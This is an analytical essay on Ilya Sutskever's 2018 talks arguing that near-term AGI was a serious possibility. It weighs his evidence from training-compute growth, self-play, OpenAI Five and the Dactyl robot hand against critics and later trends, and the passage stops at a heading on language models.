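# Ilya Sutskever's 2018 talks on near-term AGI: the claim, its evidence and how it has held up

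## What Sutskever said in 2018, and how firmly

Ilya Sutskever is a computer scientist and a co-founder of OpenAI, the San Francisco laboratory that later released ChatGPT. At the University of Toronto he developed AlexNet with Alex Krizhevsky and their supervisor Geoffrey Hinton. AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a large margin in 2012 and drew much of the field towards neural networks. Sutskever left Google to help start OpenAI in December 2015, was its research director at the start of 2018 and later became its chief scientist. OpenAI was a non-profit at the time, and Elon Musk, Sam Altman and other backers had committed $1 billion to it.

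In 2018 Sutskever gave four talks that bear on artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the best known, at the AI Frontiers Conference in San Jose on 9 November, he argued that near-term AGI, "while highly uncertain", "should be taken as a serious possibility".

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This economic test does not require consciousness, and a machine could pass it while remaining poor at things nobody pays for. The charter contains no forecast, only the remark that the timeline "remains uncertain". With audiences and interviewers, Sutskever sometimes used a harder standard, speaking of computers that do everything better than people. This difference matters when comparing his remarks on timing.

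### The ideas behind the talks

A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, engineers feed it examples, measure how far its output is from the right answer and adjust every weight slightly to shrink the error. Backpropagation calculates which way each weight should move. Deep learning means training networks with many layers, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training.

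Reinforcement learning works without a list of right answers. In *OpenAI Meta-Learning and Self-Play*, a lecture at MIT, Sutskever described it as adding some randomness to your actions, comparing the result with what you expected, and, if it was better, changing the weights so that you do more of the same. The mathematics of policy gradients, a common family of methods, closely matches this description. Differentiating the expected reward with respect to the weights gives a rule that raises the log probability of each action in proportion to the reward that followed it. Sutskever told the students that the method is simple and robust but also wasteful, since it needs a great many attempts.

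In self-play, the system learns by competing against copies of itself. The opponent is always about as good as the learner, so the learner wins roughly half the time and the difficulty rises with its skill. Meta-learning aims to produce a system that picks up new tasks quickly. It treats a whole task as a single training example. The network receives, say, ten examples of an unfamiliar task as its input and has to learn how to use them. Sutskever called meta-learning "a beautiful idea that doesn't really work, but it kind of works". He said its main limitation is that the new tasks must come from the same distribution as the training tasks, whereas new kinds of tasks keep coming up in real life.

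### From MIT to San Jose

Sutskever gave the MIT lecture first, as a guest in course 6.S099, Artificial General Intelligence. An online summary, *Meta Learning and Self Play*, dates it to 1 February 2018, and Tencent Cloud's *2018MIT课程:通用人工智能* (2018), a January repost of the course timetable, lists him for 7 p.m. that day. The video went online on 25 April.

He began by asking why deep learning works at all. He said it is a theorem that the shortest program that does very well on your data will also generalise best to new data, because it must have captured every regularity in the data. But finding that program is computationally intractable, and a small change to a program can alter everything it does. Small circuits are easier to search, because backpropagation can change their weights a little at a time until equations of the form f(xᵢ; θ) = yᵢ hold across the training data, where xᵢ is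 an input, yᵢ the right answer and θ the weights. A network with 50 layers is then a parallel computer that runs for 50 time steps, which is enough for a good deal of reasoning. He noted that two hidden layers are enough to learn to sort a list of numbers.

This is the deepest reason in any of the four talks for thinking that existing methods might reach general intelligence. If training amounts to a search through possible computations, no kind of thinking is obviously off limits. But the theorem is about programs and backpropagation searches circuits, so applying the theorem to backpropagation is an analogy. The search also isn't guaranteed to succeed. In the questions afterwards, Sutskever agreed that one can construct data sets for which finding the best network is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a fast general method. He said practitioners "just try gradient descent anyway, and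 somehow it works".

The second half of the lecture was about self-play, which appealed strongly to Sutskever because it turns compute into data. Good training data is scarce, but a system that plays against itself can generate as much as its processors allow. He expected processors for neural networks to become dramatically faster over the next few years. His example was OpenAI's bot for one-on-one matches in the video game Dota 2, which had gone from random play to beating the world champion in about five months.

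Sutskever then offered what he called "a speculative digression". Human brains grew quickly over the past two million years, and his theory was that they did so once a person's standing in the tribe mattered more for survival than lions and tigers did. When the main problem is other creatures with large brains, a slightly larger brain helps. He added that apes and some birds evolved similar social behaviour separately, with very different brain structures. He reasoned that a sufficiently rich self-play environment ought therefore to produce a society of agents with language, negotiation, trade and politics. If such a society is a plausible place for fully general intelligence to emerge, and if the Dota bot's rapid improvement would carry over to it "once all the details are right", then its agents should become more competent very rapidly.

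The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but Sutskever asserted neither. The second is a big leap, since the bot improved inside a single game with an unambiguous winner. Sutskever himself said the biggest open question in the field was how to get agents trained through self-play to solve useful tasks that people specify from outside. The conclusion is also only about how fast progress might be once somebody has built the right environment, not about when that will happen.

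He was much firmer about whether machines would overtake people. He told one questioner that a computer that can do anything better than a human "will happen, 'cause the brain is physical", and he expected such systems to arrive before anyone understood how the brain works. He said only that this would happen "soon or, you know, whenever it's gonna happen".

That spring he gave a shorter version at ScaledML, a conference on large-scale machine learning. *Ilya Sutskever's Talk Transcript at ScaledML 2018* (Hart, 2018) records him ending his discussion of self-play with a point he called "more speculative", asking whether such a system could lead all the way from the present to AGI. His reasons for hope were that self-play provides a perfect curriculum, that it turns compute into data, and that "if you set it up just right" there is basically no bound on the complexity agents can reach. He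 did not answer yes. A yes would seem to require taking an agent out of self-play and fine-tuning it on a task that was otherwise out of reach, which he had said moments earlier nobody had yet done.

Sutskever gave the third talk in the autumn of 2018 to a friendlier crowd, several hundred engineers at NTECH, an internal conference of the chip maker NVIDIA. Professional players had beaten OpenAI's Dota team that August. Martin reports in *Reinforcement Learning ‘Really Works’ for AI Against Pro Gamers, OpenAI Trailblazer Says* that Sutskever praised *Profiles of the Future*, the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's book about how people had doubted inventions such as the aeroplane and space travel. In Sutskever's example, the Americans decided that nobody could build a 200-ton rocket, "so the Russians went on and built a 200-ton rocket".

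This argument shows that confident experts have been wrong about what engineers could build, so their confidence alone should not settle the question of AGI. It doesn't establish that doubters are usually wrong, because a list of doubted inventions that worked leaves out the ones people doubted correctly. The rocket is also a favorable example, because the physics was known and the open question was size, whereas nobody in 2018 knew whether AGI was a matter of size.

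Sutskever brought the pieces together in one argument at AI Frontiers on 9 November, which Synced's *OpenAI Founder* reported a few days later. OpenAI had reviewed the six years of progress since AlexNet, in which deep learning had "repeatedly and rapidly broken through" barriers that people had thought insurmountable. The error rate on ImageNet fell from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.1 per cent in 2016. On a standard English-to-French test, the BLEU score, which measures how closely a machine translation matches human ones, rose from 37 in 2014 to 45 in 2018. Generated images had become convincing, and reinforcement learning had produced systems that beat professionals at several games. This progress rested on a 300,000-fold rise in the computing power used for training. Researchers still had no good answer to problems of unsupervised learning (learning from data without labels), robustness,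 reasoning and abstraction, but Sutskever saw no sign of the advance stopping. He concluded that near-term AGI was a serious possibility and called for work to start on the risks. He named three: goals that the operator specifies wrongly, malicious use, and an economy that booms without improving human lives.

Sutskever's argument is inductive. Barriers kept falling as the computing power that seemed to drive progress kept growing, so one should not assume that the remaining barriers will last long. Its weakness is that the barriers that fell were mostly tasks with a score. Reasoning and abstraction had no agreed score, and rapid improvement on ImageNet is little evidence of progress on them.

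Sutskever's "serious possibility" wording dates from November. He did not tell the MIT students that AGI might be near, although the video of that talk has "Artificial General Intelligence" in its title. He told them why self-play was promising and, in answer to a question, that simply training larger language models would go surprisingly far. At the time, OpenAI had not yet published its charter, its analysis of training compute, or its work on the Dota team OpenAI Five and the robot hand Dactyl.

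### What could count against it

The November claim gives no date or probability. "Near-term" could mean five years or twenty-five, and a "serious" possibility could be one in twenty or one in two. This makes the claim very hard to refute by waiting. Suppose that in 2018 one person gave AGI by 2028 a 10 per cent chance and another gave it 1 per cent. If 2028 passes without AGI, the result barely favours the second person, who gave that outcome 99 per cent against the first person's 90. If AGI does arrive, the result favours the first person by ten to one. Someone who calls AGI a "serious possibility" therefore gains much more credibility if it arrives than they lose if it doesn't.

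The claim still contradicts the many people who were sure in 2018 that AGI was generations away. It also rests on premises we can check, chiefly that training compute would keep growing and that deep learning would keep overcoming obstacles. These premises are a better test of the claim than the date AGI arrives, because the case for it would have collapsed if compute had stalled in 2019 or larger networks had stopped improving, whatever happened to AGI itself.

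The sentence is also partly advice, since with "should be taken as" Sutskever was telling his audience how to act. The higher the stakes, the less likely something has to be to deserve attention. In its article, Synced quoted the philosopher Vincent Müller, who thought that even a 3 per cent chance of disaster from AGI would be reason enough for research. On that reading, Sutskever could be right even if the probability of near-term AGI was very low.

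Synced's headline was "Short-Term AGI Is a Serious Possibility". Sutskever's slides included the words "while highly uncertain", but neither the headline nor the sentence Synced quoted from the stage includes them. Synced's reporter did add that he was offering no guarantee. Anyone who knows the talk only from the headline will think he was more certain than he was.

### The same message from others at OpenAI, and from Sutskever later

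Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, made much the same case throughout the year. On 26 June 2018 he appeared before a House of Representatives hearing on narrow and general AI (hearing charter in National Security Archive, 2018). In *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, he argued that AGI could come sooner than people commonly expected, and cited the same growth in compute as evidence. He told the members that OpenAI did not know whether an "incoming tsunami of compute", together with better algorithms, would be enough, and that it seemed "unwise to be too confident in either direction". He was firmer about hardware, predicting substantial increases every year for at least five years, but he gave no date for AGI.

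The day before, Brockman had described the field as being "in a bit of a fog" about whether its simple ideas would go further (VentureBeat, *OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman on the transformative potential of artificial general intelligence*, 2018). *OpenAI and the path toward safe AGI* (Brockman, 2018), a conference talk on 6 September, drew on robotics, Dota 2, language and the compute trend. By December he was telling a podcast audience about "rapid acceleration" towards AGI and the 300,000-fold increase (This Week in Startups, *TWiST Live! OpenAI Greg Brockman on rapid acceleration toward artificial general intelligence*, 2018).

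In March 2019 OpenAI set up a new company, OpenAI LP, in part to raise more capital. The same day, Brockman and Sutskever argued in *The OpenAI Mission* that the rapid progress of deep learning had made AGI worth serious attention, but admitted that its distance was "hard to know". They listed the three risks from the November talk, and OpenAI repeated them in nearly the same words in its own announcement. The claim was therefore an institutional position, and Brockman's agreement does not count as an independent opinion. OpenAI also had an interest in the claim, since a laboratory that exists to build AGI would struggle to raise money if it said AGI was remote.

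Sutskever's own remarks from around that time are less definite than the slide. *The man who revolutionized computer vision, machine translation, games and robotics* (2018), a profile AI Frontiers published before its November conference, reports that he thought it likely that human-level AI would come one day, "quite possibly in our lifetimes". In April 2019, on Voices in AI's *Episode 85* (2019), the host, Byron Reese, asked him what OpenAI was for. Sutskever answered that computers would eventually be as smart as people or smarter "in every single way", and that this would take "some number of years, something [like] tens of years, it's unknown".

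I doubt this was a retreat from November, or at least his words don't establish one. "In every single way" is a stricter standard than the charter's "most economically valuable work", so it would naturally take longer to meet. "Tens of years" was also only one of the possibilities he ran through before he got to "unknown". Later in the conversation, according to Voices in AI, he said that nobody knows how long AGI will take, since nobody knows what problems lie ahead, and that "important missing pieces exist". He was surer about the tools, and thought the field would probably keep using deep learning all the way to general intelligence.

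The clearest statement of Sutskever's position comes from a documentary released in November 2023, which uses interviews filmed between 2016 and 2019. He says there is some probability that AGI will happen pretty soon and some that it will take much longer, and that the first is high enough to take seriously. His November 2018 claim was the same but left out this uncertainty. He also says that many very experienced machine-learning researchers are sceptical, and suggests they may have missed that computers for neural networks might become 100,000 times faster within a small number of years.

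## The measured evidence: growth in training compute

The 300,000-fold rise in training compute was the most precise evidence in Sutskever's November talk. The figure came from *AI and Compute*, an analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez that OpenAI published in May 2018. They reasoned that algorithms, data and computing power all drive progress in AI, but only computing power is easy to measure.

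### How OpenAI measured it

Amodei and Hernandez chose relatively well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail to estimate how much. They measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a full day, or about 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.

"AI and Compute" counted operations directly where it could. AlexNet went through 1.2 million images 90 times, with about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image. Each step counts as two operations, and the total is tripled to include the backward pass, which adjusts the weights. This gave 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. When a paper lacked these details, "AI and Compute" multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and the assumed fraction of that speed achieved, usually a third. For AlexNet, which trained on two graphics processors for five or six days,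 this gave 0.0058, so the two methods agree closely.

AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that Google's DeepMind published in October 2017, is at the other end. Ryan Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) puts its training at 1,860 petaflop/s-days, a little over 300,000 times AlexNet's.

A 300,000-fold rise is log₂(300,000) ≈ 18.2 doublings. At OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months, they take about 62 months, or 5.2 years, which is close to the actual gap between the two systems. Annual growth is then 2^(12/3.4), or about 11.5-fold. In a 2019 addendum that Sutskever co-wrote, OpenAI found that compute had doubled only about every two years from 1959 to 2012. At that pace, compute would have risen sixfold in 5.2 years.

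OpenAI aimed to estimate compute to within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough to give a useful doubling time. Even if the first and last estimates were each off by a factor of three in opposite directions, the doubling time would still be between about 2.9 and 4.1 months.

The choice of systems matters more, because a list of runs that used a lot of compute for their time leaves out important work that used little. OpenAI put some of that work in an appendix, including the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*, at 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 1/20,000 of the compute used to train AlphaGo Zero. The paper introduced the transformer, the design behind the GPT models and most other large language models since, but it played no part in the trend.

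### From the trend to AGI, and the objections

Because compute is an input, inferring near-term AGI from its growth requires assuming that the growth will last, that capability will keep rising with it, even in reasoning and abstraction, and that the growth will reach the amount of compute AGI needs. OpenAI made a weaker claim, that more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance "at least within many current domains". Its data contain no evidence about how much compute AGI would need.

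OpenAI gave reasons for thinking the trend could last several more years. Start-ups were designing chips specifically for AI. Researchers had found several ways to spread training over more chips, and some of these could be combined. The hardware for the largest runs cost only single-digit millions of dollars to buy, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. Companies also owned much larger fleets of chips for running finished models, and could use some of them for training instead. OpenAI conceded that cost and physics would eventually end the trend, but thought it "a mistake to be confident" that it would not continue in the short term.

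Carey objected that spending could not keep up with the trend for long. The compute used in the largest runs was growing tenfold in a little under a year, but compute per dollar took 4 to 12 years to grow tenfold, so nearly all the growth had to come from spending. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million and considered two limits on the cost of a single run. The company limit was around $20 billion, which Amazon and Google each spent per year on all their research and development. The government limit was about $200 billion, the cost of an American effort on the relative scale of the Manhattan Project. On the trend, a run would reach the company limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government limit in 5 to 6. An error in Carey's conversion makes these times a few months too long, but this does not affect the argument. Much cheaper specialised chips might add three or four years,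 so Carey gave the trend 3.5 to 10 years at most.

Carey did not think this ruled out AGI. If the trend lasted even 3.5 years, the largest run would use about 7 million petaflop/s-days, enough to simulate a human brain for 18 years on a mid-range estimate. A program that learned as efficiently as a person, from similar data, could then in principle learn what an 18-year-old knows. But nobody knew how to write such a program, and estimates of the compute needed for the simulation ranged from 200 petaflop/s-days, which AlphaGo Zero had already passed, to 7 × 10¹³.

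In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a post revised in February 2019, Ben Garfinkel argued that the rapid growth in compute could be a reason to expect slower progress in AI. If people had underestimated how fast compute was growing, they had also overestimated how much each increase achieved, because the progress they saw had taken far more compute than they thought. Someone who believed that compute was still doubling every two years would have attributed the progress since AlexNet to 2.6 doublings. OpenAI's figure was 18.2, so each doubling had produced only a seventh as much progress as that person believed. If Carey was right that the growth would soon become too expensive to sustain, one should expect progress to slow soon, with AI less advanced by then than people had hoped.

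Garfinkel noted that people in other fields, such as drug development, usually take rapidly rising research spending as a bad sign for future progress. Garfinkel allowed that faster growth in compute would bring AGI closer if there were separate evidence of how much compute AGI needs, if growth would reach that amount before it stopped, and if having the compute were nearly enough to build AGI, but thought it very hard to make a convincing case for all three.

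Garfinkel's argument was a better objection than Carey's to the way OpenAI used the data, because it applies even while the growth continues. Carey's limits allow several more years of very fast growth, in which a lot could happen.

### What happened to the trend

Brockman told Congress in June 2018, "We expect this to continue for the next 5 years". Carey, who quotes the prediction, called it bold, and it failed quickly. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites a calculation by Alex Lyzhov that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. On the 2018 trend, compute would have grown more than a thousandfold between the two models.

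Record training compute had almost stopped growing, which is close to the outcome that would have defeated Sutskever's argument. But a Go program held that record, and training runs in other areas, which had started much smaller, were still growing quickly. Sevilla and colleagues found that between 2009 and 2022, training compute doubled every 4.8 months for language systems and every 6 months for vision systems.

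"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" covers 123 notable systems, against OpenAI's 15. It reports that training compute doubled every 5.7 months from 2012 to 2022, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.9 to 6.7. For the years OpenAI had covered, the doubling time was 3.7 months, so OpenAI had measured its period about correctly. The paper suggests that OpenAI may have mixed two groups of systems. In late 2015 a few companies began training models with budgets far above everyone else's, starting with AlphaGo. A line drawn from ordinary systems in 2012 to these flagship models in 2017 includes a one-off jump in funding, and extending the line assumes that the jump will keep happening. Compute for the flagship models alone doubled about every 10 months up to 2022, although with only 16 models the interval is about 8 to 17 months.

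The slowdown had little to do with Carey's spending limits, since one rough estimate put the cost of training GPT-3 at only $4.6 million. Sevilla and colleagues suggest other causes, including the chip shortage that began in 2020, the difficulty of splitting one model across many chips, and companies' reluctance to keep raising budgets at the same rate.

Growth has been fast since then, though never as fast as in OpenAI's chart. *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026 by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and AI chip performance per dollar has risen 49 per cent a year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in compute. Spending has therefore been the main driver, as Carey said, accounting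 for about three quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

Slower growth has also delayed the point at which training runs become too expensive. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), xAI's Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train in 2025, one fortieth of Carey's limit for a private company. That limit now looks low. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on all its computing, not on one run, at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. In a middle scenario in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the hardware for the largest run costs $200 billion by 2030, an amount Carey thought only a government could afford.

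### Extending the 2018 line

Training AlphaGo Zero took 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or about 1.6 × 10²³ operations. GPT-4 came out 65 months later, in March 2023. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have doubled 19.1 times by then, a 570,000-fold increase, and the largest training run that month would have used about 9 × 10²⁸ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

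Epoch AI has named Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. In October 2026, The New York Times gave a higher figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, nearly an octillion (10²⁷) operations, as quoted by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. October 2026 is 108 months after AlphaGo Zero, enough time for 31.8 doublings at one every 3.4 months.

| Run | Date used | Estimated operations | 2018 trend from AlphaGo Zero | Shortfall |
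|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 1.6 × 10²³ | (starting point) | none |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁸ | about 4,000-fold |
| GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | just under 10²⁷ | 6 × 10³² | about 600,000-fold |

Errors in the estimates can't explain gaps this large. The trend could not have lasted this long. On Carey's assumptions about prices, a training run that kept to the trend would have cost between $250 billion and $2 trillion in March 2023, and more than the world produces in a year by October 2026.

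The compute used in the largest known training run grew about 6,000-fold from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-6 Astra, or 2.6-fold a year. The earlier increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, which impressed Sutskever's audience in 2018, took about five years. An increase that large has not happened again in the nine years since AlphaGo Zero. It would take a run of about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, roughly 50 times what GPT-6 Astra used.

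The growth rate depends heavily on the starting point. Parekh also gives the New York Times figure for GPT-1, 18 quintillion operations in 2018, and notes that GPT-6 Astra used about fifty million times more. That is ninefold growth a year, almost the old rate. But GPT-1 used about a 9,000th of the compute of AlphaGo Zero, and much of the rise since then is language models catching up with the compute DeepMind had already used on Go. This is also why Epoch AI's fivefold rate for language models is higher than the 2.6-fold growth of the overall record.

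### Rising capability on a slower curve

The sharp slowdown in progress that Garfinkel's pessimistic reading pointed to has not come, even though the largest training run fell 600,000-fold short of the trend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of extremely difficult mathematics. If capability depended only on the size of the largest run, the shortfall should have left AI far behind what believers in the trend expected.

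One reason is that developers learned to get better performance from the same amount of compute. Before about September 2024, they typically spent a hundred times more compute on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, than on the post-training that follows. Researchers then found ways to use reinforcement learning in post-training to make models reason through a problem before answering. Epoch AI estimates that this cut the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance roughly tenfold, though the figure varies from test to test. In its example, a developer who had been spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could cut pre-training to $20 million, keep post-training at $2 million, and get the same performance.

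Each whole-numbered GPT generation up to GPT-4 used around a hundred times more compute than the one before. GPT-5 very likely used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but still did better on many useful tasks such as coding. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Extra compute brought smaller gains without better methods. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, but testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

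The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, fits this account. The best score among models that do not reason in this way had been rising by 6 points a year, and the best score overall has risen by 14 a year since the first reasoning models. Meanwhile, growth in training compute, the quantity OpenAI had chosen to track, has slowed. Epoch AI puts Grok-3, released in February 2025, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and the largest known run only about doubled in the next 20 months. The compute figures are somewhat uncertain because companies now disclose little about training, and Epoch AI has to infer some figures from test scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2.

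Compute still mattered, because finding better methods takes many experiments, and the total for a final run leaves out the compute they use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, the year it released the cheaper-to-train GPT-5. Amodei and Hernandez counted single runs because they expected these to be the best guide to how powerful models would be, but by 2025 a laboratory's total compute was probably a better guide.

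Epoch AI also argued in September 2025 that the compute savings from reasoning methods could not continue for long, since post-training would soon use as much compute as the rest of training. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra did use more, as the New York Times figure for it is about 15 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that Brockman called it OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 processors.

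GPT-6 Astra's total is also more than 11 million petaflop/s-days, above the 7 million that Carey used as the middle estimate of the compute in a human childhood. Carey had expected the trend to reach that level by about the start of 2022. The comparison supports part of Sutskever's claim, because training runs that might be large enough for AGI did arrive within a decade. It cannot show that they are large enough, since that depends on whether a language model learns as much from each operation as a brain does.

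Further growth will be harder to achieve. Longer training runs account for about a third of the increase since 2018, but Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects training runs for leading models to reach that length around 2027. To keep up the pace after that, developers will have to add chips faster, but the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year.

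## The demonstrated evidence: games, robots and language

Growth in computing power supports Sutskever's argument only through what researchers built with it. In 2018 he pointed to rapidly improving test scores and to OpenAI's own work on games and robots. He said much less about language models, which turned out to matter more.

### The benchmark record

The list he showed in November began with ImageNet, a contest in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. An answer counts as right if the correct category is among the program's five guesses. By 2016 the error rate had fallen to 3.1 per cent. Brockman had told Congress that people get about 5 per cent wrong.

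The translation scores are harder to interpret. BLEU takes the share of the words in a machine translation that also appear in a human one, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and combines the four shares, p₁ to p₄:

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BLEU lowers the score of translations that are shorter than the human reference, since a program could otherwise do well by producing only the few words most likely to match. A good translation also loses points wherever its wording differs from the reference, so a score of 45 doesn't mean that 45 per cent of the sentences are right. The rise from 37 to 45 shows that machine translations had moved closer to human wording, but not that the machines understood the text.

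Sutskever also showed pictures from BigGAN, a generative adversarial network. This type of system trains two networks against each other, where one learns to produce images and the other learns to tell them from photographs. Synced published some of the BigGAN images at 512 by 512 pixels.

These results all came from neural networks. Brockman told Congress that neural networks had replaced hand-written rules in one field after another, and that a system able to learn image recognition could learn speech recognition too. This is good evidence that the method is general. But each trained network did only one job, and AGI requires a single system that can do most jobs.

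High scores can also overstate how well a network does its one job. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues, including Sutskever, warned that a model at human level on a benchmark may be worse at the underlying task, because it can exploit accidental patterns in narrow training data. They also listed the best English-to-French translation score they knew of, a BLEU score of 45.6 from 2018. Scores on this test had stopped rising while language models were improving quickly, so the benchmark was a poor guide to where the next advance would come.

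### OpenAI Five

OpenAI's largest project in 2018 was OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. Two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map, and each player controls a hero with its own abilities. Players see only the parts of the map near their own team's units. OpenAI Five made around 20,000 decisions per hero in a typical 45-minute game, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go.

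*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI Five learned. The system used five copies of a network with about 159 million weights, and each copy controlled one hero. The network played against its latest version in 80 per cent of games and against older versions in the rest. The team rewarded it for winning and for smaller successes, such as collecting gold or damaging buildings, which they chose from their knowledge of the game. In a small experiment that rewarded only winning, the network still learned to beat a simple hand-written program, but it needed far more practice.

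Self-play supplied that practice. In June 2018 Brockman said it amounted to 180 years of games a day. The training run lasted 180 days, spread over ten months. At that rate it would have covered about 32,000 years of play, more than 20,000 times the experience Brockman attributed to a top professional.

On 5 August 2018 OpenAI Five won a best-of-three match against a team that included four people who had played professionally. It lost the third game after the audience picked bad heroes for it, as OpenAI (2018) reported. Later that month it lost to paiN Gaming and to a team of Chinese stars at The International, the Dota 2 world championship. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), it had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. In November Sutskever listed Dota 2 among the games in which machines beat professionals. This was true of the one-on-one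 version, but machines had not yet beaten the best teams.

That changed on 13 April 2019, when OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none. OpenAI (2019) called it the first AI to beat the world champions in an esports game. The company then let the public play against it for four days to see whether people could find a weakness. OpenAI Five won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games, or 99 per cent if the 3,140 games that opponents abandoned are excluded.

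These wins came in a reduced version of the game, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without the items that let a player control several units at once. OpenAI Five followed hand-written rules for which items to buy and which abilities to improve. It also received information about the game directly, as about 16,000 numbers, while a person has to click around the screen to find the same information.

By the match against OG, training had used about 770 petaflop/s-days, roughly two fifths of AlphaGo Zero's total. That figure covers only the processors that updated the network, which accounted for about 30 per cent of the cost. Once the design was settled, the team trained a new network from scratch with 150 petaflop/s-days, and it beat the old one in more than 98 per cent of games. Much of the original computation had gone into training the old network through repeated changes to the game and the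 software.

OpenAI Five is strong evidence for one of Sutskever's premises, that a known algorithm with enough compute can solve problems that look too long and complicated for it. Berner and colleagues suggested that their methods could solve any zero-sum game between two teams, provided hundreds of thousands of copies of the game could run at once. Hardly any paid work meets those conditions. Brockman's examples of what AGI would do included starting companies and writing books, but nobody can simulate a company's first year 100,000 times and reliably measure how well it did.

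### The robot hand

OpenAI's robotics project, Dactyl, tested whether skills learned in simulation would work in the real world. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to a requested position. They used OpenAI Five's training software without modification, which is further evidence that the method is general.

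A physical hand is too slow and breaks too often to supply the practice that reinforcement learning needs. A simulator can supply it, but no simulator matches reality exactly. Domain randomization deals with this mismatch by varying the simulator. In each simulated attempt, Andrychowicz and colleagues changed the friction, the weight of the block, the strength of the motors and many other properties, without giving the network the new values. To succeed, the network had to infer the physics from how the block moved. After the hand had handled a block for five seconds, the researchers could tell from the network's internal memory whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80 per cent of cases.

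Learning this adaptability through full randomization took about 100 years of simulated experience, compared with about 3 years to learn the task in a fixed simulator. In each trial the hand received one target position after another until it dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 successes. The median number of successes was 50 in simulation and 13 on the real hand. Without randomization, the median on the real hand was 0.

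Martin reports that Sutskever, speaking at NVIDIA that autumn, said of domain randomization that "the idea works really, really well". It worked well for the block. With an eight-sided prism, the team got a median of 5 turns in a row on the real hand after further training, and with a ball they never got more than a few.

In October 2019 OpenAI showed the same kind of hand solving a Rubik's cube. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, had automated the randomization, so that the range of simulated conditions widened whenever the network coped with the current one. They ran ten trials with each of two ways of sensing how far the cube's faces had turned:

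| How the system tracked the faces | Half of a full scramble (15 face turns) | Full scramble (26 face turns) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors inside the cube | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Cameras only | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The full scramble takes 26 quarter turns to solve, the most any position needs, and very few positions need that many. An ordinary program, the Kociemba solver, chose the moves, and the network carried them out. Gary Marcus, a New York University psychologist and prominent critic of deep learning, objected that OpenAI's publicity hid this and made the result look like a feat of reasoning. Akkaya and colleagues do state plainly that they studied sensing and control. But Marcus was right that the paper's title suggests more, and a 20 per cent success rate with a specially built cube is far from dependable.

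The hand's ability to adapt was the more interesting result. In simulation, the network took about 1.6 seconds longer on its first flip of the cube than on later ones, and slowed again when the researchers erased its memory or changed the physics. Akkaya and colleagues called this meta-learning, though the network was learning only the physics of one task. They also reran the 2018 block-turning network on their updated hand, where its median fell from 13 to 2, while their best new network reached 42.

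OpenAI later closed its robotics team. Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led it, explained in 2021 that progress was faster in fields with plenty of data. Researchers still use the team's technique, automatic domain randomization, to train simulated hands to turn a cube, as in *EigenDEXplore* (2026).

Dactyl was partial evidence against the objection that reinforcement learning works only in games. It is weaker evidence for near-term AGI than OpenAI Five is, because a century of simulated practice produced one skill, which carried over poorly to other objects and even to a modified version of the same hand.

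### An answer about language

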